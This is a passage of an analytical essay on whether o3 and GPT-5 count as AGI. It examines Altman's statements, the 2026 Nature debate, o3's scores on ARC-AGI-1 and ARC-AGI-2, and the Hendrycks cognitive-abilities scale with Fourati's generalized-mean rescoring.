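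Marcus took "jagged" to mean the same thing as his own "pointillistic", and he and Mollick do seem to agree that o3's abilities are uneven. They disagree about whether "AGI" should appear anywhere in the description of such a system. Mollick's phrase doesn't settle that, because he never specified how many areas are "enough" or how much unreliability would disqualify a model.

### What Altman thought was missing

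Altman did not share Kazemi's view of OpenAI's models. On January 20, 2025, amid rumors that the company had secretly achieved AGI, he posted: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he also told fans to cut their expectations by "100x". OpenAI had already released o1 and was testing o3, so the denial presumably covered both. But earlier that month, Altman had written that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense.

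At a press briefing before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but said it lacked something quite important, or many things, needed for AGI as most people define it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*. His main example was that GPT-5 does not keep learning from what it encounters after release. He said an AGI should have this ability, according to an AFP report republished by ScienceAlert. *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) gives the same reason for his denial that GPT-5 is AGI.

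Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience. A language model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but the conversation does not change its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues two months later, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Altman treated continual learning as a requirement for AGI. At the same briefing, he described GPT-5 as strong almost everywhere. He said talking to GPT-3 was like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 a college student, and GPT-5 a PhD-level expert on any topic. A model like that would easily pass Kazemi's test, which counts tasks and so lets strength in some areas make up for a missing ability, but it failed Altman's because no other strength could replace continual learning. The requirement makes good sense if AGI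 is supposed to do people's jobs, as in OpenAI's charter. It is harder to defend as a requirement for intelligence, since a brilliant person who can't form new memories would still seem intelligent.

Altman's later statements about AGI were looser. On a podcast in December 2025, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and turn to defining superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He told *Forbes* that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close, then said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually and that AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said AGI felt "pretty close". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) described this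 as one of his most direct statements about AGI. In these remarks, as reported, Altman did not name a model that qualifies or explain whether continual learning was still a requirement.

### The 2026 argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published the most developed argument of Kazemi's kind in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that the language models of the time already had human-level general intelligence. Those models were well ahead of o1 and o3, but the criterion fills some of the gaps in Kazemi's. It starts from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. "Almost all" is stricter than "most", and "cognitive" makes it somewhat clearer which tasks count.

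Chen and colleagues also replaced the count of tasks with three tiers of evidence, which Johnson described for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that models had met the first two tiers, and thought it unfair to demand the third because few humans meet it. o1 would have been a doubtful case for the expert tier, because the version that entered the informatics olympiad passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 200 times the normal number of submissions.

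Much of the comment argues that various missing abilities don't matter. Chen and colleagues answered the objection that models learn inefficiently by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is a good reply about slow learning, but it doesn't address Altman's complaint that a model stops learning altogether. They answered the objection that models have no bodies by saying that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence, and that demanding a body is an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the definition refers to what humans can do, and some of that involves controlling a body.

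Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded on their short reply in *Nature* in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They objected that Chen and colleagues had weakened the term AGI, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high benchmark scores don't show such competence. They cited a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even when told of the uncertainty.

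That study is better evidence than a list of blunders because it identifies an ability, recognizing when one doesn't know enough, that a comparison of final answers would miss. But it is still evidence from behavior, since the researchers found the difference by looking at confidence and reasons as well as ratings. It supports testing models more widely but doesn't show that behavior is the wrong thing to test.

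A commenter at Leiter Reports had a different objection, that comparing a model with individual humans is lopsided. Chen and colleagues did not expect a model to match number theorists at number theory, since no person masters every field. But the commenter pointed out that a model has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and expected that a human with the same resources would do at least as well. The commenter likened the comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, setting its path beside a bird's and announcing that we had achieved flight. The objection is reasonable if the question is how efficiently a system thinks, but if the question is what it can do, a system that could do everything a person can would be impressive whatever resources it used.

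Other critics hold that no performance would be enough. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argued that defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". Feser also argued that computers can only simulate intelligence because they respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but that we can explain what language models do as statistical prediction of text.

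Vannacci's argument seems too strong. Explaining everything people do in terms of neurons would not show that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict text also doesn't explain how it solves a given problem, and Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, stressed that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged. Feser's objection to the definition is harder to dismiss, but his argument about simulation would apply equally to GPT-4o, o3 and any future computer. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to reject Kazemi's and Cowen's verdicts, but can't use it to tell whether o3 was closer to human-level AI than o1.

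## o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet's criterion can distinguish o3 from o1 because it depends on how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems and because a computer could in principle meet it. When OpenAI announced o3-preview in December 2024, Chollet called the model a breakthrough but said it was not AGI. Both judgments relied heavily on its results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles he published in 2019. The o3 that OpenAI released four months later scored much lower on the same set, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

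### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) set out the criterion, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. This efficiency is relative to what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. A developer can get high skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a tester can infer little about intelligence from skill without knowing what went into producing it. A chess program that has played millions of games will beat someone who learned the rules last week, but the beginner may have learned far more from each game.

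By this standard, exams like those OpenAI gave o1 are a weak test of intelligence. A better test would use problems that nobody can prepare for and that require only knowledge everyone has. Chollet's puzzles require what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four.

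Each puzzle consists of grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in as many as ten colors. The solver usually sees two to five pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that objects fall down.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, show a harder one, which contains colored rectangles with holes in them and other shapes that also have holes. A solver could reason like this:

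1. Between the input and the output, the shapes change color.
2. Something must determine each shape's new color. It might be the shape's size or position, but a rule based on either has to work for every example.
3. The number of holes does work. Each shape takes the color of the rectangle that has the same number of holes, so the rectangles are a color key.
4. In the new grid, the solver reads the key and colors the shapes. If the rectangle with two holes is green, the shapes with two holes become green.

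None of this requires any facts about the world. Even someone who has solved many other puzzles still has to work out what the holes mean in this one.

The score is only the percentage of puzzles solved. It doesn't measure how much the solver practiced beforehand or how much computation each answer took, both of which matter for Chollet's definition. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, didn't require its reports to include cost until it tested o3-preview.

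### The December 2024 test of o3-preview

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on 100 "semi-private" puzzles. It does not publish these, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test their models, so they could leak. OpenAI chose two levels of test-time compute. The results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Time per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
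|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | About $27 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

ARC Prize estimated the costs from the later list price of another model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The token counts indicate that o3-preview's extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. The model used 33.5 million tokens for 600 samples at the low setting and 5.7 billion for 102,400 samples at the high setting, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The extra attempts solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with o1, letting it answer each AIME problem 1,000 times.

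ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. At its low setting, o3-preview therefore cost about five times as much as a person, and at its high setting about 900 times as much. If intelligence is efficiency, that counts against calling its performance human-level. But money is a crude measure of efficiency, as ARC Prize acknowledged when it called cost a starting point. Cheaper chips would lower the price of the same answers without making the model better at learning.

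The model's preparation is a bigger problem for the comparison. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview had trained on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of its 400 puzzles. The training was legitimate, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles partly so that developers can train on them, and each test puzzle has its own rule. But Chollet's definition takes experience into account, and most people who try these puzzles have never seen one before. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the results don't show how much it helped.

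Methods that few people would call intelligent could also do well on ARC-AGI-1. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute force, trying large numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fit the examples. By the time of the o3-preview test, a large combination of cheap competition entries could score 81%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that a model's accuracy on a benchmark is a good proxy for its underlying competence. o3-preview's score was more impressive than the 81% because OpenAI had built the model for general use, not only for puzzles, though its practice on 300 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles makes the difference less clear.

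### A harder set of puzzles

Chollet and colleagues had begun work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. One reason was that ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute force. Another was that two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, so the test could not measure differences among the best human solvers. A third was that competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles over four competitions, and each score leaked a little information about the puzzles.

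ARC-AGI-2 has the same format and assumes the same core knowledge. Its grids are generally larger, with more objects in them, and its puzzles overlap less with patterns a solver could find elsewhere. The main change is that solvers have to combine rules:

- Several rules can apply at once. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the colored objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.
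- A step can depend on the result of the step before. If the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, the solver can't skip ahead.
- The context can change the rule. A solver might have to stack shapes on the left or on the right, depending on the color of their outlines.
- Symbols can have a meaning that holds only in that puzzle, like the holes in the example above.

Combining rules defeats brute force because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. A program with 100 basic operations can find a one-step rule in at most 100 tries, but there are a million possible sequences of three steps. People look at the grid and usually notice what changed, so an additional rule may take them only another minute or so. The reason combined rules are so hard for language models is less clear. Chollet and colleagues report from experience that symbols with a temporary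 meaning have been a major challenge for leading AI systems, but they don't explain why in detail.

To check that people could still solve the puzzles, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two attempts. Testers took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average. Their performance had no clear relationship with their occupation or their self-reported skill at programming, mathematics and puzzles, which is some evidence that the set doesn't depend on specialized knowledge.

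### The April 2025 test of released o3

ARC Prize ran the released o3 on both sets within a week of its release. The table adds other systems for comparison:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition (brute force) | 17% | 1.6% |
| o1-pro, low setting | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Winner of the 2024 competition | 56% | 2.5% |
| Released o3, low setting | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% | 2.9% |

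o1-pro is a version of o1 that uses more compute. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 did about twice as well. On ARC-AGI-2, it is impossible to tell whether o3 was better, because Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. With 120 puzzles in the set, 2.9% is only three or four of them, and a brute-force program from 2020 managed about two.

The 2024 winner's scores are nearly the same as those of o3 at the medium setting, but its developers built it for the competition, while o3 is a general-purpose model. Under Chollet's definition, similar scores don't necessarily make the two systems equally intelligent, because the specialized one had far more preparation for this kind of task.

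Released o3 also has a high setting, which uses the most compute, but ARC Prize did not give it an official score because it usually timed out or failed to respond. It returned answers for only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63. It would probably have been below 82%, because the answers that came back early were more accurate than the later ones, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that models with less compute failed. On ARC-AGI-2, the high setting answered 15 of 120 puzzles and got about one right. The medium setting failed to return only seven ARC-AGI-1 answers, which ARC Prize marked wrong.

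Besides being a different model, released o3 differs from o3-preview in several ways:

- o3-preview handled only text, while released o3 also accepts images.
- Released o3 can't use as much test-time compute as o3-preview did.
- OpenAI did not train released o3 directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though the model has probably encountered some, since many are public.
- OpenAI tuned released o3 for chat and other products.

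OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. As of that December, the best verified ARC-AGI-2 score for any commercial model was 37.6%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (ARC Prize, 2025), so GPT-5 had no verified score above that. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a partial mark for induction, the ability to infer a rule from examples.

### From 87.5% to 2.9%

It is tempting to put o3's best score beside its worst and conclude that a small change in the puzzles wiped out nearly all of its ability. But 87.5% and 2.9% are results from different systems, with different amounts of compute, on different tests. The published scores allow a rough split of the 85-point difference:

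| Change | Score before | Score after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,024 samples to 6, both with o3-preview | 87.5% | 75.7% | About 12 |
| From o3-preview to released o3 at the medium setting | 75.7% | 53% | About 23 |
| From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, both with released o3 | 53% | 2.9% | About 50 |

By this count, the harder test, ARC-AGI-2, accounts for about 60% of the drop. The other 35 points come from o3's lower score on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

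The split depends on the order of the steps, though. If o3-preview with 1,024 samples would have scored 20% on ARC-AGI-2, putting the change of test first would attribute 67.5 points to the test and leave only 17 for the change of system and the loss of compute. If it would have scored 5%, the test would account for 82.5 points and the other two changes for two. The order matters because scores can't go below zero, so once a test is hard enough that every system does badly on it, switching to a weaker system can hardly lower the score.

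The size of each drop also depends on the setting. With released o3 at the low setting, the score falls 35 points with the change of system and another 39 with the harder test. OpenAI changed the model, the compute, the practice on ARC puzzles and the tuning all at once, so the 23-point drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Practice on the training puzzles may have inflated o3-preview's score, but not necessarily by the full 23 points.

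### Which people count as the human level

Whether any version of o3 reached the human level on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which people it is compared with. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on average human performance. It tested 1,729 workers recruited online on the 800 public puzzles. On the 400 evaluation puzzles, the harder half, the workers solved 60.2% within the two attempts the rules allow and 64.2% within three.

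| Human standard on ARC-AGI-1 | Score | o3-preview, 6 samples (75.7%) | o3-preview, 1,024 samples (87.5%) | Released o3, medium (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average online worker, two attempts | 60.2% | Above | Above | Below |
| Mark for ARC Prize's grand prize | 85% | Below | Above | Below |
| The two people who tried the private puzzles | 97% and 98% | Below | Below | Below |
| Any of about ten online workers per puzzle, two attempts | 97.8% | Below | Below | Below |

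o3-preview could be called human-level by comparison with the online workers, but not with the two testers. Chollet and colleagues describe the 1,024-sample result as the first to surpass the "nominal human baseline". However, the 85% in the table is the score a team needs to win the prize, not a measure of human performance.

The comparison with average workers is imperfect because the workers did the public evaluation puzzles, which have generally turned out to be easier than the private ones, while the o3 scores in the table are for semi-private puzzles. But o3-preview still beat the average worker by more than 20 points on the public evaluation set, scoring 82.8% with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024.

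Released o3's score is closer to the human average. About a quarter of the workers on the evaluation set dropped out before finishing. If we assume they would have failed every puzzle they skipped, the human average falls to 52.4%, about the same as released o3's 53%. LeGris and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic.

Individual workers' scores also varied widely around the average. A third of the workers solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, usually five, and a sixth solved none, so a model that scores 60% resembles neither group.

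On ARC-AGI-2, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. ARC Prize also stresses that people can solve 100% of the puzzles, which is true by construction because ARC Prize removed the puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. That 100% describes the testers as a group. A typical tester would fail about a third of the grids, and so would not reach the human level if that meant 100%. The choice of human baseline would matter a great deal for a model that scored 70%, but the released o3 scored 2.9%, far below all three baselines.

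### Chollet's reasons for calling o3 a breakthrough

Chollet began his argument with the slow improvement of earlier models. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in roughly the same period. If size determined scores, they should have risen much more. o3-preview's 75.7% therefore suggested that OpenAI had added something new, and Chollet wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI capabilities.

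Chollet thought of an ordinary language model as a store of many small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits and runs it. This can make it very good at familiar tasks, but it fails when a task needs a program that isn't in the store. Chollet thought o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program while working on the problem. This program is the chain of thought, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the model writes and then follows. Chollet guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains, using another model to evaluate them.

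The test scores support the claim of a breakthrough better than they support this account of how o3 works. Even the released version of o3, which wasn't trained directly on the puzzles, scored 53%, while ARC Prize found that typical systems that write a single chain of thought score at most about 30%. Practice on ARC puzzles therefore can't fully explain the advance. But Chollet admitted that his description of the mechanism was speculative. The token counts fit a simpler possibility equally well, that the system wrote 1,024 separate chains of about the same length and chose among the answers. Chollet also assumed that o3 depended on chains of thought labeled by human experts, whereas OpenAI credited reinforcement learning when it described o1.

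### Chollet's reasons for denying that it was AGI

Chollet had said repeatedly that passing ARC-AGI would not prove that a system is AGI. The puzzles are a research tool for directing attention to an unsolved problem, and a system could solve them while lacking other abilities. Failing easy puzzles, however, is evidence that a system is not AGI.

The main evidence against o3-preview being close to human-level AI was that it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it left about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles unsolved, and ARC Prize described these unsolved puzzles as straightforward for humans. Chollet took such failures as a sign that o3-preview differed fundamentally from human intelligence.

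The word "straightforward" needs some care, because in the study by LeGris and colleagues, only 22 of the 400 evaluation puzzles were solved by every worker who tried them. Many of the rest are easy for some people and very hard for others. Evidence that o3 lacks something people in general have should include failures on puzzles that nearly everyone can solve.

Chollet also saw a weakness in the way o3 seemed to work. A chain of thought in ordinary language can't be tested by running it, as a computer program can, so another model has to evaluate it and may get this wrong on unfamiliar problems. The worry is reasonable, but it relies on the same guess about how o3 works as the explanation for its success.

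Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. To show that this was still possible in December 2024, he predicted, based on early data, that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person could still score over 95% without training.

The released o3's score of 2.9% is well within Chollet's forecast, which if anything overestimated the model. The score doesn't strictly test the forecast, because the forecast concerned o3 at high compute and ARC Prize could score the released model only at the low and medium settings. It also doesn't show that o3-preview with 1,024 samples would have done equally badly. The forecast about people is harder to assess. The average tester scored far below 95%, but Chollet specified a smart person, and accuracy varied considerably among testers. The forecast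 was right on the point most important to the argument, that people could still make puzzles that ordinary adults could solve and o3 mostly could not.

### Whether the test lets its designers move the mark

A natural objection to Chollet's test is that the puzzle designers can indefinitely delay the point at which a model counts as AGI. When a model masters one set, they look for tasks it still can't do, so it is no surprise that they find some. When o3-preview scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, which had been used for five years as a measure of general intelligence, the designers were already preparing a harder set, ARC-AGI-2.

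ARC Prize accepts part of this. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it describes the series as a way to measure the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". The puzzles have to change as AI improves, but the condition for AGI stays the same, which is that the designers can no longer find tasks that show a gap. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) treat this as a method, revising the tests in response to progress until no gap remains. By that standard, they judged that AGI had not arrived.

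Another good reason to replace a test is that developers can train for it. Chollet and colleagues think this has happened to both sets of puzzles, deliberately or not. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning used the correct ARC color for each number, though their prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on the reasoning that worked. A score obtained this way reflects a lot of practice, which Chollet's definition tries to discount.

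These replies answer the charge that ARC Prize changes its tests arbitrarily, but they don't fully answer the worry that its standard may be too strict. A single odd weakness, such as failing a kind of visual puzzle that every person finds trivial, would disqualify a system as AGI even if it could do every job in the economy. The test also counts only tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It would be easy to write questions that o3 answers in seconds and nearly all adults fail, and an AI that applied the same rule to people could conclude that they lack general intelligence. Chollet could fairly reply that human abilities have to set the standard because the aim is to compare AI with human intelligence. But the test then measures whether a system has every ordinary human ability, which is more than many people mean by "AGI".

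It is also impossible to observe that a task can't be created. We can only observe that designers have tried for a while and failed, which is more convincing the harder they tried. It is more practical to look at how long each new test stays hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 did so for five years. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and scores systems by comparing the number of moves they make with the number people need. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a percentage of correct answers. The leading models scored below 1% at launch. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves and 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

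AI systems have now beaten ARC-AGI-2 as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85% on the benchmark's private puzzles in results released on December 4, 2026, with a top score of 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% when it can carry its reasoning from one move to the next, while the best score in the standard setup is 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will require inventing new ideas and is due in early 2027.

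## GPT-5's score of 57 percent on human cognitive abilities

Chollet's puzzles mainly test one ability, inferring a new rule from a few examples. A model could master them and still be unable to remember a conversation the next day. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure AI across the major areas of human cognition. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. On their scale, where 100% is AGI, GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4.

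The paper's 33 authors include Marcus, who criticized Cowen's claim about o3, and Kevin McGrew, who has helped develop the theory of human intelligence that the scale is based on.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

When many people take many short tests, some of the scores are correlated. Someone who knows a lot of words, for example, will probably also do well on general knowledge. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find clusters of correlated scores, and they interpret each cluster as a sign of an underlying ability. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of over a century of this work.

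The theory arranges abilities in three layers (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits. The middle layer contains the broad abilities, such as memory and processing speed. The top layer is a single general factor, called *g*, which reflects how people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

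Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, at least implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore draw on psychometrics, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found neglected in the debate about AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues build their scale from ten broad abilities in the middle layer. Each is worth 10 percentage points because they take no position on which abilities matter most in a machine. Most of the subtests correspond to narrow abilities. They don't use *g*. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other cognitive tests well, but they don't assume that this holds for AI. They leave out touch and movement to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

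### GPT-5's profile

| Ability | Example of a task | Points out of 10 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 9 | Culture (1) |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 7 | Induction (2), adapting to a changed rule (1) |
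| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 4 | Images and video (3), sound (2), combining senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | Everything (10) |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for a minute | 4 | Making things up (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 4 | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generating images and video (1), scanning (1) |
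| Auditory processing | Decide whether two nonsense words rhyme | 6 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm and music (1 each) |
| Speed | Close browser tabs as fast as possible | 3 | Seven of ten subtests, including reaction times |

GPT-5 earned 36 of its 57 points on the first four abilities, which is 90% of the 40 points available for them. It earned 21 of the 60 points available for the other six, or 35%. The first four consist mainly of things a model can learn from text and demonstrate in text, while the other six mostly involve seeing, hearing, remembering and reacting.

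On-the-spot reasoning accounts for only 3 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing, so the claims that it reasons at roughly a human level and that it lacks much of the range of human abilities can both be right.

Two of the three points GPT-5 lost on reasoning may reflect weak perception instead. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, and a colleague discuss the lost points in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). They report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, which asks the solver to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. When the same problems were described in text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic made models much worse at them. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining problem is probably perception. Hendrycks and colleagues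 test induction with matrices, giving two points for the verbal version and two for the pictures, so GPT-5's two out of four would fit this explanation. The explanation does not cover the third lost point, which was for adapting to a changed rule.

### How graders award the points

The scale has no fixed dataset and no program that computes the score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and suggest tests, and a person decides how many points a model deserves. They expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. Because the dataset isn't fixed, a model can't get 100% just by training on published questions, and graders can switch to better tests as they appear. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a model has memorized the originals.

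Most of the subtests are worth one or two points, and many have a pass mark:

- For science, a model gets both points if it earns the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. Knowing all three earns nothing extra.
- For each version of the matrices, a model gets no points if it is below the average person, one point if it is above average, and two if it reaches the 90th percentile.
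- To avoid losing four points for making things up, a model has to give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, without searching the web. GPT-5's rate was over 30%.
- For visual reasoning, a model needs more than 80% on each of five benchmarks to get its two points.

Pass marks can hide a lot of progress. On part of SPACE, one of the five visual benchmarks, Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 43.8% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for people. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people but still got zero for visual reasoning. Likewise, a model that cut its rate of false answers from 30% to 6% would gain no points.

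Some reports put GPT-5's total at 58% because the paper gives two different scores for working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 five points in their summary table, but the points in their detailed table add up to four (two for text, none for sound, one for vision and one for combining senses). With four points, the total is 57%, which is also the figure on their project page.

A typical graduate would score below 100%, so GPT-5 was probably closer to such a person than 57% suggests. By definition, about nine in ten people would miss at least one point on each version of the matrices. A full score also requires top exam grades in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, as well as multivariate calculus, a good sense of rhythm and the ability to spot a wrong note. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, writes that 100% represents the human level, which is a natural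 reading of "well-educated adult", but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything they test, and that a college degree is not enough. They give no total for any actual person, so it is impossible to tell how much closer GPT-5 was to a typical graduate.

### Adding the scores or penalizing the gaps

Adding up the ten scores is equivalent to taking their ordinary average, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. The maximum of 10 points per ability limits this, since GPT-5 got no extra credit for knowing more than any person does. But a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would still score 90%.

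Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example. They warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia and that its total could be misleading, so they recommend always reporting the profile of scores with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. If they take that analogy seriously, adding up the scores is an odd choice. Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) considers the scale a major improvement on tests of single skills, but asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should be called generally intelligent.

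Fourati proposed a stricter rule, using a family of averages called generalized means:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of abilities and each *s_i* is a score between 0 and 1. To calculate M_p, raise every score to the power *p*, take the average, and then raise the result to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores count for more. The formula doesn't work when *p* is exactly 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. With two abilities, the three averages come out as follows:

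| Scores | Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% and 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 100% and 25% | 62.5% | 50% | 40% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the problem with applying the geometric mean to GPT-5. This mean multiplies the scores together, so the zero for memory storage makes the result zero, however good the other nine scores are.

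To deal with this, Fourati averaged M_p over every value of *p* from −1 to 1, so that the result depends on lenient rules as well as strict ones, and replaced any score of zero with one in a million. With both changes, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

The replacement matters more than it might seem to. Fourati chose one in a million because it is too small to affect the other scores, which is true, but it does affect the final result. The middle row of the next table has Fourati's figures for GPT-5, and the other two rows apply the same method with different replacements:

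| Value used in place of zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| None (a true zero) | 0% | 22% |
| One in a million | 16% | 24% |
| One in a hundred | 39% | 36% |

Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a hundred, but the choice changes the geometric mean by 23 points. Fourati's measure is more stable, and 24% is close to what a true zero would give. (Fourati used the uncorrected profile that adds up to 58%. With four points for working memory, the result is about 23%.)

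Most of the difference between 57% and 24% comes from memory storage alone. Fourati considered a hypothetical successor that scores 3 out of 10 on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. This would raise the ordinary average by three points and Fourati's measure from 24% to about 55%. The successor's scores would still range widely, from 30% to 100%, so the measure mainly detects abilities near zero and is fairly insensitive to other gaps.

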